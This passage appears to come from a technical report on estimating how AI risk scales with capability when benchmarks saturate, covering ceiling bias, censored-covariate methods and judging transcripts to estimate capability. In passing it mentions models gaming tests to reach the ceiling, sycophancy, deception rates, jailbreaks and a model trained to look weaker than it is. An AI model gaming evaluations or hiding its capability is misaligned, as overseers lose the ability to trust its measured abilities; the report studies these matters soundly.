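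Even a minor bias can produce many false findings. In *Type I Error Inflation in the Presence of a Ceiling Effect*, Austin and Brunner (2003) simulated studies that control for a capped variable, such as a health status index on which many people get the top score, and then test a second variable that has no effect on the outcome. A test at the 5% level should find a significant effect one time in 20, but in large samples the rate approached 100%. Austin and Brunner considered several statistical fixes but mainly recommended building scales that have no ceiling.

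More data makes this worse because the bias stays the same size while the standard error shrinks, so the test eventually becomes almost certain to find an effect that doesn't exist. *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression* (Brunner and Austin, 2009) explains that this happens when the tested variable is correlated with the true, uncapped version of the control. Release date and training method almost certainly meet this condition. The paper also shows that logistic regression has the same problem when the control is badly measured. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 250 observations each, it wrongly flagged an irrelevant variable 957 times. The simulated control had random error rather than a ceiling, and the settings were harsh: half the variation in the measured control was noise, and the two true variables had a correlation of 0.9.

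Studies of model behaviour, such as Järviniemi and colleagues', are vulnerable to this because they have few models and very many runs. If such a study controlled for capability with a saturated benchmark and treated each run as an independent observation, its standard errors would be tiny, and almost any variable that differed between the models at the ceiling would have a highly significant coefficient.

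### Raw accuracy, log-odds of accuracy and latent scales

The example so far uses a benchmark that measures capability exactly up to 5. Analysts more often regress risk on the score itself, a transformation of it, or an estimate of latent capability, and these measures behave differently when scores are near 100%.

Raw accuracy is the simplest covariate, but it performs worst. Using the expected scores on the 100-question benchmark, least squares gives a slope of 0.028 log-odds per percentage point. Accuracy rises 46 points from capability 2 to capability 3, so the estimated odds of an incident increase by a factor of 3.6, more than twice the true factor. Above capability 5, accuracy rises by less than one point in total, so further gains in capability barely change the forecast. The forecast for a perfect score is 0.23%, which is lower than with the capped reading and is the highest any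 model can get.

Converting accuracy to log-odds removes the S-curve. On this benchmark the log-odds equal 2 × (capability − 2.5), so risk would be an exact straight-line function of them if every model got its expected score. But real scores come from a finite number of questions. The model of capability 6 answers all 100 correctly about nine times in ten, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to substitute a finite number. The table shows the result when the top four models get perfect scores and the other four get their expected scores, with the log-odds converted to units of capability.

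| Score entered in place of 100% | Capability it implies | Fitted risk slope | Predicted risk for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 5.1 | 0.69 | 0.29% |
| 99.9% | 6.0 | 0.57 | 0.31% |
| 99.99% | 7.1 | 0.44 | 0.32% |

An arbitrary choice about the third or fourth digit moves the slope from well above the true value to below it. The forecast for the top models barely changes, because all four get the same value either way. The transformation corrects the compression of scores just below 100%, but it doesn't help with scores at the ceiling. When some questions are faulty, its formula also needs to use the practical ceiling instead of 100%.

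A latent scale, such as one fitted with item response theory, can distinguish the strongest models if the data include tasks that they sometimes fail, and the risk regression can then recover the true slope. A scale fitted only to the saturated benchmark provides no more information than the score. Software for fitting these scales often avoids infinite estimates by pulling extreme ones towards the average, so models with perfect scores again get the same value. The standard error reflects how little information the data provide about such a model, but an analyst who copies only the point estimates into the risk regression loses this measure of uncertainty.

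Using leaderboard rank instead of score avoids a maximum, but rank treats every gap between neighbours as equal and orders tied models by chance. Brunner and Austin replaced a control variable with its rank, without any ties, in an otherwise standard linear regression. The test of an irrelevant second variable gave a false positive in 544 of 1,000 simulated data sets.

### Published regressions of risk on capability

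Few published studies relate a safety outcome to a capability measure across many models, and most of those either studied models that scored below the ceiling or left open whether a ceiling affected their estimates. Analysts should therefore expect the bias in the running example because it follows from the arithmetic, more than because anyone has found it in a published risk estimate.

In the broadest study, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a capability score for 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K, and HellaSwag. They rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and variance and took the first principal component, the weighted combination along which the models differ most. This component captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then computed rank correlations between the capability score and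 a range of safety benchmarks, all oriented so that higher means safer.

More capable models did worse on several of the safety benchmarks. Capability had a correlation of −0.67 with avoiding sycophancy (repeating back the answer a user prefers), and of −0.81 to −0.88 with safety scores on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where fewer correct answers count as safer. The correlations were weaker, at −0.28 to −0.43, for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

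Ren and colleagues report no check for saturation in their main text. Their capability score is a weighted sum of raw accuracies on 12 benchmarks, so it has a maximum, and a model that has already mastered several of the benchmarks can gain only on the rest. Rank correlations reduce the problem because compressing the scale does not change the order of the models, though noise can still reorder them near the top. As a useful cross-check, Ren and colleagues also report correlations with training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, which has no ceiling. They had compute estimates for 21 of the 26 models. Compute had the same correlation with sycophancy as the capability score did, and slightly stronger correlations with hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, so a ceiling probably did little harm to those results. However, the correlations do not measure how much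 risk rises per unit of capability, so nobody could use them to forecast the risk of a new model.

In a cybersecurity exercise with experts, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* used the hardest Cybench task a model can solve as the capability covariate, and measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. These times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours across the five chosen tasks. Seven experts gave estimates for every task, and the analysis excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. The estimated chance of creating the malware rose from a baseline of 25% without AI to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that saturates Cybench.

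The models of the time were far from saturating the benchmark. In the tests the study cites, they reliably solved most tasks that took people up to 32 minutes and only a few harder ones. The estimate for saturation was therefore a forecast about models that did not yet exist, and the curve ends at that point. The experts disagreed a great deal, but the spread in their estimates does not cover capabilities beyond saturation, because nobody asked them about those.

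With this approach, one ceiling can also affect a risk estimate several times. In their wider method, Murray and colleagues condition separate parts of a risk model on benchmark results, then combine them by simulation. If a saturated benchmark made three of these parts each too low by a factor of 1.5, and the estimate multiplied them, the total would be too low by a factor of about 3.4.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Chatbot Arena ratings as the covariate. These ratings come from people's votes between pairs of models' answers and have no maximum. The researchers related the ratings of 14 models to the models' performance in simulated oversight games. They fitted a straight line with an optional plateau at either end, choosing the shape with a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. The plateaus are in game performance, which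 stops improving once a model plays as well as the game allows.

A ceiling on the risk measure flattens the estimated slope, and a ceiling on the capability score steepens it. If both measures are at their ceilings, the points cluster in one corner of the plot and hide the relation. This could easily happen with the deception rates of Xu and colleagues, several of which were close to 100%, if the capability scores were also saturated.

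Engels and colleagues forecast that oversight would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game, when the overseen system is rated 400 points above its overseer. These forecasts assume no plateau, but the ratings of the 14 models span only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. A covariate without a ceiling removes the bias described above, but forecasts for models beyond the observed range still depend on the relationship staying linear.

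## Estimating the regression with scores at the ceiling

A ceiling score is a censored observation. Statisticians have studied regressions with censored covariates for decades, mostly in medicine, where an instrument can't measure a substance below its detection limit, or a study ends before every patient has been diagnosed. Their methods differ mainly in what they assume about the unobserved values.

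### Dropping the models at the ceiling

The simplest method is to delete every model at the ceiling and fit the line to the rest. In the running example, this leaves the models with capability 1 to 4, and the fitted slope is exactly 0.5 when there is no noise. The method works because it selects models by capability, and a straight line has the same slope over any range of capability.

*Exploring the validity of the complete case analysis for regression models* (Ashner and Garcia, 2023) gives the precise condition for deleting cases to be valid. Given the true covariates, the regression's errors must average zero both among the cases kept and among those deleted. A fixed ceiling normally meets this condition, but the condition can fail if some models reach the ceiling by exploiting loopholes in the tests and also misbehave more than others of equal capability. Deleting them then removes models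 with unusually high risk, so the fitted line is too low.

Ashner and Garcia simulated such a failure in a linear regression. The estimated slope stayed within 2% of the truth, but the intercept was 13% too low with a quarter of the cases censored and 109% too low with three quarters. The slope stayed accurate because the simulated shift in the errors was the same at every value of the covariate; a shift that grew with capability would bias the slope too. Even if only the intercept is wrong, the error affects every prediction in a risk forecast. The condition is nearly impossible to check from the data because it concerns unobserved values. Ashner and Garcia recommend drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the outcome to the censoring.

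Many regression packages drop missing values by default, but they keep a capped score of 5 because it is a number. To exclude it, the analyst has to recode it as missing first.

Even when the condition holds, dropping censored observations makes the slope estimate less precise. When Ashner and Garcia simulated 400 observations and censored a quarter of them at random, the standard error of the slope rose from 0.08 to 0.10. With three quarters censored, it was 0.39. Logistic regressions did worse. In some settings the slope was off by up to 24% with 400 observations and up to 16% with 1,200, which Ashner and Garcia attributed partly to having too few cases left.

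In the running example, fitting the regression to four models instead of all eight makes the standard error 2.9 times as large for the slope and about 3.9 times as large for the fitted log-odds at capability 8. Suppose each model's log-odds have a standard error of 0.3, which takes about 11 incidents per model. The 95% interval for the risk at capability 8 is then 0.46% to 0.98% with all eight models and 0.15% to 2.9% with four. If the analyst must also estimate the noise from those four points, the interval widens to roughly 0.03% to 15%.

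These figures apply when the log-odds are equally precise for every model. If each model has the same number of runs instead, the four models at the ceiling produce 88% of the incidents, and deleting those models multiplies the standard error of a logistic slope by about 4.7.

Dropping the capped readings gives unbiased estimates, but they vary so much that they aren't always more accurate. Keeping the readings puts the log-odds of the capability-8 model 0.86 too low, but the estimate hardly varies. With fewer than about eight incidents per model, keeping them gives a more accurate forecast for the strongest model on average. For the slope, keeping them is more accurate on average below about three incidents per model. More incidents per model reduce the variance from dropping the readings but not the bias from keeping them.

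If the models at the ceiling are dropped, the analyst also can't place a new model with a perfect score on the fitted line. Its capability could be anything from 5 upwards, so if risk rises with capability, the analyst can conclude from the line only that its risk is at least 0.15%.

### Substituting a fixed value

The analyst can keep the four models and assign them all the same capability value. Using the cap as that value gives the slope of 0.71 described in the previous section. The slope is correct only if the assigned value equals the models' true average capability.

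| Capability entered for all four models at the ceiling | Fitted risk slope |
|---|---|
| 5 (the cap) | 0.71 |
| 6.5 (their true average) | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.37 |

Laboratory scientists routinely replace readings below a detection limit L with L, L/√2 or zero. Kong and Nan (2018), in *Semiparametric Approach for Regression with Covariate Subject to Limit of Detection*, tested these substitutions on 1,000 simulated data sets of 400 observations each, with 30% of the readings below the limit. In their logistic regression the true coefficient was 2. The average estimate was 1.60 with L, 1.45 with L/√2 and 0.31 with zero, while dropping the censored cases gave 2.05. All three substitutions made the coefficient too small here, as can happen when other covariates are correlated with the censored one.

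In the same article, Kong and Nan analysed diabetes and arsenobetaine, an arsenic compound, in 730 men, 24.1% of whom had levels too low to measure. Dropping those men gave a coefficient of −0.20 with a p-value of 0.31. Keeping them and using the detection limit as their level gave −0.32 with a p-value of 0.03, so the substitution made the result statistically significant.

Substitution can be tolerable when very few values are censored. *Epidemiologic Evaluation of Measurement Data in the Presence of Detection Limits* examined limits on the outcome, whereas here the limit is on the predictor. It found that entering half the detection limit could bias the results unless only 5–10% of the measurements fell below it. In the running example, 50% of the scores are censored.

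### Imputing values above the bound

Imputation replaces each censored value with an estimate that respects the bound. Lotspeich and Alt (2025), in *Improved computational efficiency and stability when imputing censored covariates*, use the average of all the values that the true covariate could take above its bound:

imputed capability = c + (∫ S(x) dx, from c to infinity)/S(c)

Here c is the bound, 5 in the example, and S(x) is the share of models with capability above x. The second term is the average distance above the bound. If capability is exponentially distributed, this term is the same for any bound. If it is 1.5, every model at the ceiling is assigned 6.5 and the slope is 0.5.

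The imputed values depend on S(x) above the ceiling, where a saturated benchmark provides no information. A common approach estimates S(x) without assuming a shape and integrates up to the largest observed value. Lotspeich and Alt warn that this biases the imputed values when the largest observed value is itself censored, as it always is when scores reach a benchmark's ceiling. They prefer to assume a named distribution, but two distributions can agree closely below the ceiling and have very different averages above it. The average is infinite for some versions of the log-logistic distribution, which has a heavy tail.

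Replacing the hidden values with their true mean doesn't always remove the bias either. Kong and Nan also tried this, although a real analyst wouldn't know that mean, and the estimated coefficient was still 1.68 instead of 2. According to their article, the approach is reliable only in linear regression, and only when the censored covariate is independent of the others. Capability is unlikely to be independent of release date and developer.

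Multiple imputation draws several values for each censored case, fits the regression to each completed data set and adds the variation between the fits to the standard error, which keeps the confidence intervals from being too narrow. Atem and Matsouaka's *Linear regression model with a randomly censored predictor* (2018) compares several versions, and its draws also use the outcome when it is strongly related to the covariate. In a risk regression, this means inferring a model's capability partly from how often it caused incidents.

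### A likelihood over the unseen capability

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. For a model whose capability nobody knows, the method averages over every capability the model might have. Each model contributes

∫ P(incidents | x) × P(score | x) × f(x | z) dx

and the analyst multiplies the contributions of all the models and searches for the values of a and b that make the product largest.

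P(incidents | x) is the probability of the observed number of incidents if the model's capability is x. For a model with n independent runs, it is a binomial probability with a risk per run of 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b × x))). P(incidents | x) is the only factor that contains the risk slope b.

P(score | x) is the probability of the observed benchmark score at capability x, taken from the benchmark's S-shaped curve. For a perfect score on the 100-question benchmark, it is 0.8% at capability 4, 51% at 5, 91% at 6 and 99.8% at 8. This factor almost rules out capabilities below 4 but is practically flat above 6, so it barely distinguishes between higher capabilities. If some questions are faulty, the practical ceiling enters the calculation through this factor.

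The last factor, f(x | z), is the distribution of capability among models with known characteristics z, such as release date and training compute. It reflects the analyst's assumptions about how far above the ceiling a model's capability might be.

If a benchmark measures capability exactly up to 5 and cannot distinguish capabilities above it, as in the running example, the expression simplifies. A measured model contributes P(incidents | x) × f(x | z) at its known capability, and a model at the ceiling contributes the integral of the same product from 5 to infinity. Vazquez, Ashner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Establishing the Parallels and Differences Between Right-Censored and Missing Covariates* that for an ordinary missing value the integral covers the entire range. Software written for missing data would therefore discard the fact that the model reached the ceiling. The same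 expression handles any measurement reported as "at least" some value, such as some of METR's time horizons.

The calculations are not hard. *SurvRegCensCov*, a package for survival data (Hubeaux and Rufibach, 2014), computes one numerical integral per censored case at each step of maximizing the likelihood. Hubeaux and Rufibach tested it on a single simulated data set, a trial of 400 patients in which the covariate was below the detection limit for 5% of one group and 35% of the other, and the treatment had no effect of its own. An analyst who used capped values could easily credit the treatment with an effect, as in the earlier example of the training method. The maximum likelihood estimates were 0.67 for the covariate's coefficient (the true value was 0.7) and 0.14 for the treatment's, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.47.

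Kong and Nan test a two-stage version of the method in larger simulations. It first predicts the censored covariate from the other covariates, without assuming a distribution for the prediction errors, and then maximises the likelihood. In logistic regressions with 400 observations, dropping the censored cases raised the variance of the coefficient by 32% compared with complete data, while the two-stage method raised it by 9%. Both had little bias.

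The evidence is mixed on how much bias results when f has the wrong shape. Austin and Hoch, in *Estimating linear regression models in the presence of a censored independent variable*, found at most negligible bias for maximum likelihood, even when they misspecified the joint distribution of the covariates. Atem and Matsouaka assumed a normal distribution and found larger bias when the covariate was highly skewed, but when it was close to normal, the likelihood did better than the alternatives. An analyst can't tell which case applies, because the part of the distribution that matters is above the ceiling, where the scores don't show its shape.

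Leaving f unspecified does not solve the problem. Kong and Nan note that without assumptions about the tail, likelihood estimation amounts to dropping the censored cases. Rigobon and Stoker likewise showed that censored observations generally carry no information about the slope unless the analyst specifies the distribution. Incidents at the ceiling could come from models slightly above it if risk rises steeply with capability, or from models far above it if risk rises slowly, and only an assumption about f can favour one explanation over the other.

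### Inverse probability weighting

Weighting uses only the measured cases and gives more weight to those that were more likely to be censored. A case with a one-in-four chance of being measured gets a weight of 4, so it also represents three similar unmeasured cases. Matsouaka and Atem estimate these chances from the other covariates and the outcome. Weighting assumes that the estimated chances are correct and that none is zero.

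With a fixed ceiling, the chance of being measured is 1 for every model below capability 5 and 0 for every model at or above it. The four weaker models therefore each get a weight of 1, while the weight for the others would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined. Weighting the four measured models gives the same answer as dropping the others. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, a paper on clinical trials, calls this a structural violation and notes that a larger sample cannot fix it.

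Weighting is useful when evaluators have given a harder test to only some of the strong models. Suppose they test half of the models above capability 5, mostly those that have already caused incidents. Dropping the untested models would then overstate risk at high capability. Weights could correct this if the analyst knows how the evaluators chose which models to test. Tested models without incidents must stand in for untested ones, so the method fails if the evaluators tested only models that had caused incidents.

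### Bounds that assume only that risk does not fall with capability

The methods so far either leave out the models at the ceiling or assume something about their distribution. An analyst can instead estimate the range of risks consistent with the data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) sets out a 2002 result by Manski and Tamer for covariates known only to lie within an interval. It needs three assumptions: each interval contains the true value, the expected outcome never falls as the covariate rises, and the interval gives no further information about the outcome once the true value is known. The risk at capability x is then at least the average risk of any group whose interval ends at or below x, and at most the average risk of any group whose interval starts at or above x.

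In the running example, the risk at capability 3.5 is between 0.055% and 0.091%, the risks of the models at 3 and 4. At capability 5 the lower bound is still 0.091%, and the upper bound is 0.37%, the average risk of the four models at the ceiling. Above 5, no interval starts high enough to give an upper bound, so we know only that the risk at capability 8 is between 0.091% and 100%.

More runs or more models of the same kind don't narrow these bounds. The bounds also rest on an assumption that is plausible for misuse but doesn't fit the reward-hacking rates described earlier. The third assumption fails if models reach the ceiling by gaming the test and misbehave for the same reason.

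Asher, Novosad and Rafkin (2018), in *Partial Identification of Expectations with Interval Data*, tighten such bounds in ways that carry over to benchmarks. One way is to estimate the average over an interval instead of the value at a point. The average risk at the ceiling is known to be 0.37%, and an analyst who knows which of the four models is the most capable can conclude that its risk is at least that high.

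Another option is to limit how sharply the curve can bend. This limit can also replace the assumption that the curve never falls. In the running example, the line through the four weaker models reaches log-odds of −6.5 at capability 5. A simple limit is that the slope above that point is between zero and one and a half times the slope below, which puts the risk at capability 8 between 0.15% and 1.4%. The analyst has to defend the limit, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

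Asher and his co-authors also show how a group with an open-ended definition can mislead. Deaths among American women aged 50 to 54 with no education beyond high school rose by 128 per 100,000 between 1992 and 2015. Over that time the group shrank from 64% of women to 39%, so it increasingly consisted of the least educated. For a constant 64% of women, the increase was between 29 and 38 per 100,000. Similarly, the average risk of models at a benchmark's ceiling rises as stronger models join, even if the risk at each level of capability stays the same.

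### Where the analogy with detection limits breaks

Risk regressions differ from laboratory studies in three ways that make the published simulations too optimistic.

Regressions of AI risk on capability include far fewer cases than the work of Kong and Nan, who simulated 200 or 400 observations, or Ashner and Garcia, who still had 212 patients after dropping 73% of those in a study of Huntington disease. Ren and colleagues had only 26 AI models, and Engels and colleagues had 14. If half of 14 models are at the ceiling, dropping those models leaves seven. More runs per model make each risk estimate more precise, but they don't add points along the capability axis.

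Developers also build new models from earlier ones and reuse data and training methods, so if one model is riskier than its capability suggests, related models probably are too. Suppose the eight models come from two developers, four from each, and the errors within each family have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average error is then 2.5 times what it would be for independent models, so the eight models estimate the average about as precisely as three independent ones. The standard formulas assume independence and would give intervals that are too narrow.

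The most important difference is where the censored values lie. A concentration below the detection limit must be between zero and the limit, so even a bad guess within that range is off by no more than the limit. Those readings come from the people with the least exposure, who usually matter least for the study. A capability above the ceiling has no upper limit, and the models with those capabilities are the ones the forecast is about. Dropping censored values is a sensible default for a toxicologist who wants a coefficient, but a forecaster who drops them has to extrapolate from weak models to strong ones.

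### Hidden capabilities from the release trend

A forecaster therefore has to assume something about the hidden capabilities, and could extrapolate them from the release trend. As in the earlier example about release dates, suppose the eight models came out one per quarter in order of capability. Capability rose by one unit per release across the four measured models. If that trend continued, the models at the ceiling have capabilities 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the regression recovers the true slope.

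The trend may have changed after the benchmark stopped measuring it. The table keeps the fifth model at 5 and varies the gain per release after that. Every row uses the same log-odds of an incident for each model and the same least-squares method.

| Assumed gain per release above the ceiling | Capabilities assigned to the four models | Fitted risk slope | Predicted risk at capability 10 | Predicted risk of the next release |
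|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 | 0.61 | 4.1% | 0.67% |
| 1 (true) | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.50 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 | 5, 6.5, 8, 9.5 | 0.41 | 0.96% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 0.35 | 0.60% | 1.7% |

The forecast risk for a model of capability 10 varies almost sevenfold with the assumed rate of progress. Assuming faster progress spreads the same rise in risk over more units of capability, so the line is shallower and the forecast is lower at any given high level of capability.

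The forecast for the next release varies much less, and in the other direction. It depends mainly on how fast risk has risen from one release to the next, which can be estimated from the incident data regardless of the models' capabilities. It is therefore the safer number to publish, but it applies only to a release that continues the trend, not to a smaller model or a sudden jump.

If the analyst turns the table into a distribution by assigning a probability of one half to a gain of 1 and one quarter each to gains of 0.5 and 1.5, the average forecast is 2.2% at capability 10 and 1.1% for the next release. These weights are a judgement. The four measured models lie exactly on a line, so a regression on them alone would show no uncertainty in the trend.

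The uncertainty also has to be shared between models. If the trend slowed down, it slowed down for all of them, and the errors in their assigned capabilities have the same sign. The likelihood above treats each hidden capability as a separate draw, whose errors partly cancel. With a shared gain g, the contribution of the models at the ceiling becomes a single integral:

∫ [product over these models of P(incidents | x(g))] × h(g) dg

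where x(g) is the capability that the gain g implies for each model and h(g) is the distribution of the gain, here the weights of one quarter, one half and one quarter.

The incident data could in principle identify the right row, because only a gain of 1 puts all eight models on one straight line. But with a standard error of 0.3 on each model's log-odds, the misfit in the other rows is too small for a conventional 5% test to reject any of them. With a standard error of 0.1, which takes about 100 incidents per model, the test would typically reject all three. The test also assumes that the risk line is straight. If the line bends at 5, a wrong gain can fit perfectly, and only measuring capability above the ceiling can distinguish a bend in the risk line from a change in the trend.

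### Choosing a method

An analyst who only wants to know whether risk and capability are related can swap the two variables, making capability the outcome, and use a standard method for censored outcomes such as Tobit regression. Matsouaka and Atem note that for a linear regression this swap gives a valid test but a biased estimate of the slope. For other purposes, the choice of method depends on how many models there are, how many are at the ceiling and what the estimate is for. The cut-offs in the table are rough judgements.

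| Models in the fit | Share at the ceiling | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Any | Testing for a relation | Swap the variables and use a censored-outcome regression |
| Any number | Under about 10% | Risk slope | Drop the models at the ceiling |
| Under about 30 | 10% or more | Risk slope | Drop them, and show the slopes under several release trends |
| Under about 30 | Any | Forecast at or above the ceiling | Fit several release trends and report the range, with bounds beside it |
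| 100 or more | 10% to 50% | Risk slope, or the effect of another variable | Likelihood, if other variables predict capability well |
| Any number, some with scores on a harder test | Any | Risk slope, when past incidents influenced who got the harder test | Inverse probability weighting |
| Any number | Any | Range of risks under minimal assumptions | Bounds, if risk plausibly never falls with capability |

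## Capability evidence in tasks that every model solves

Analysts can use the release trend to guess at capability above the ceiling, but the trend doesn't measure any particular model. Evaluators may already have a measurement of each model in the transcripts of its benchmark attempts, which record its reasoning, its messages and any commands it ran. Two models can solve the same task in very different ways, and the differences may show which is more capable.

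*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutes, tested this idea on past models, whose results on harder tasks were available as a check.

### A simulated ceiling

The researchers grouped models by release date into half-years of about eight models each. They estimated the capabilities of one half-year's models (the targets) using the previous half-year's models as references with known capabilities. The main results cover science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity for 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026.

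A task counted as saturated if the three most capable reference models all solved it. The researchers held out the harder tasks and used them, with item response theory, to measure each target's true capability. They then sampled up to 100 saturated tasks per domain and kept only the transcripts that ended in a correct answer. Every model has a perfect score on these transcripts, so any information about capability has to come from how the models worked.

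The study compared four ways of turning transcripts into estimates. Three of them use one transcript at a time: surface features such as length and hedging words, an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's content), or a rating from 1 to 10 by a language model. In pairwise judging, a language model reads two correct transcripts of the same task, in both orders, and picks the one that seems to come from the more capable model. Pairs of reference models show how the judge's picks relate to capability:

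log-odds(judge picks A over B) = k × (capability of A − capability of B)

The judge's sensitivity to differences in capability is k. Suppose the judge picks a target over a reference of capability 0.5 in 73% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of about 1. If k is 1, the target's capability is about 1.5, and if k is 0.5, it is about 2.5. The final estimate is a weighted average over all references and benchmarks, pulled somewhat towards the references' mean.

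### How well the estimates did

Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every target the average capability of the reference models. The typical error was therefore about 0.5 units of capability for pairwise judging and 1.2 for the baseline. The other three methods had mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline in a test that also penalised unstable estimates.

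The table shows the errors by domain. The last three columns come from a smaller sample of 40 tasks per domain, in which the researchers hid part of each transcript from the judge.

| Domain | Baseline | Pairwise judging | Small sample, full transcript | Reasoning hidden | Tool calls hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.94 | no tools used |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.51 | no tools used |
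| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The gain over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps and leave long records of what they tried. Hiding the reasoning at least roughly tripled the error everywhere except mathematics, where the change could be due to chance. Developers of closed models usually don't release the full reasoning, so the researchers tested six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding with reasoning hidden for every model. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six.

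But that baseline is easy to beat because it ignores that new models are usually better than old ones. If an analyst had used the study's published capability estimates to project the gain in average capability from early to late 2025 forward by half a year, and had given every early-2026 model the resulting value, the squared error would have been about 13% of the baseline's in coding, 15% in cybersecurity and 26% in science. For pairwise judging of the same models, the error was 7%, 12% and 56% of the baseline's, respectively. Both methods did worse than the baseline in mathematics. The comparison is loose, since the trend errors use capability estimates from all tasks and the judging errors use only the hard ones. Still, much of the fivefold improvement may reflect general progress that an analyst could have predicted from release dates. Judging has the advantage when a model departs from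 the trend, as a small model would.

The definition of saturation was also lenient, because a target could fail some "saturated" tasks and the judge saw only the ones the target had solved. When the researchers kept only tasks that every reference and target model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. It stayed low in coding (19%) and cybersecurity (40%), but in science it was 118%, worse than the baseline. For a benchmark of short science questions that all models answer correctly, the transcripts may therefore add nothing.

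### What the judge responds to

In one example, two models correctly found the eigenvalues of a simple quantum system. The stronger model wrote out a derivation and the weaker one recalled the result. The judge picked the stronger model whichever answer came first, citing the derivation, but missed that the derivation gave the sum of the squares of the two eigenvalues as 1 when it is 2. The judge's choice was correct but had little to do with whether the physics was right. A developer who trained a model to write less could make it look weaker without changing what it can do.

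Collecting more judgments doesn't necessarily correct such errors. In some settings the estimates got worse as the researchers added tasks, which suggests that the judge was making a systematic mistake.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, also used a language model to compare answers on saturated benchmarks, in a knockout tournament between eight models. The rankings closely matched those from judging every possible pair (rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00), at about a third of the cost. But the same kind of judge produced both sets of rankings, so their agreement doesn't show that either ranks capability accurately. A ranking is also a poor capability covariate, for the reasons given earlier about leaderboard ranks.

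### The reasoning models of early 2025

The clearest failure came when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* underestimated these models' mathematical capability by 2.1 to 3.0 units when it used judges and references from late 2024. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other models of that half-year. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error, to 3.37, so confusion over the longer transcripts was not the only cause. Surface features did far worse, with an error in mathematics of 578, against 3.4 for the baseline.

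The judges failed when capability had jumped and a good estimate would have been most valuable. Distance in capability alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because in the later half-years the error of pairwise judging didn't grow when targets were further above the strongest reference model. In early 2025, the way models were trained had changed, and so had the relation between a transcript and the capability behind it.

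The error also grows with the age of the reference models. For the science models of early 2026, it was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. The references' own capabilities have to be measured on tasks that they sometimes fail, so transcripts can extend a scale by perhaps half a year but can't replace harder tasks.

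### A provisional covariate

Until a harder benchmark is available, a risk regression can use a transcript estimate as a substitute for the capability of a model at the ceiling. The estimate enters the likelihood from the previous section as another factor, P(transcript estimate | x). This factor still varies with x above the ceiling, where the probability of a perfect score is nearly flat.

The factor's width represents the error of the capability estimate. The study set this width by leaving out each reference model in turn, estimating that model's capability from the rest, and recording the error. The width suits a target that resembles the references, but it would have been far too narrow for the mathematics results of early 2025.

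In coding, the typical error for early-2026 models was about a third of the average gain since the previous half-year. In the running example, that equals about 0.7 units if the eight models come out one per quarter. Random errors of that size for the four models at the ceiling leave the slope just under its true value of 0.5. In science, the typical error was slightly more than a half-year's gain, and equivalent random errors flatten the slope to about 0.4.

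An error shared by several models causes a different problem. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the two strongest models used a new training method with no effect on risk, and that the judge places both two units too low, at 5 and 6. The fitted slope is then 0.63, and the forecast for the strongest model is 0.41% instead of 0.67%. Both are closer to the truth than the 0.71 and 0.29% from the capped readings. But if the analyst adds a term for the training method, the regression gives it a coefficient of 1.0, so the method appears to nearly triple the odds of an incident. Analysts should therefore not use a transcript-based covariate to judge whether a new training method is dangerous.

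### Getting more from the answers

Other approaches use the answers instead of the transcripts. Item response theory gives more credit for questions that separate strong models from weak ones, whereas accuracy counts every question equally. Hofmann and colleagues tracked a small open model, OLMo2-7B, over the last 30% of its training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag did not improve consistently, but its estimated ability, measured on questions chosen to suit its level, rose steadily. The method still needs questions that models sometimes get wrong, and it assigns the same difficulty to every question that no calibration model solved.

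On multiple-choice tests, the probability that a model assigns to the correct option carries more information than whether it chose that option. A model that assigns 95% to the right answer gets the same mark as one that assigns 51%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combines such probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong results on one scale. But some providers don't release the probabilities, and models that reason before answering don't yield them directly, which excludes many of the strongest models.

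### Repeated attempts

A model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. If one model succeeds in 99% of attempts at every task and another in 99.9%, their scores on a single pass through 100 tasks will differ by about one task. The gap is much larger if a task counts as solved only when 20 out of 20 attempts succeed. The first model would then solve about 82% of the tasks and the second about 98%.

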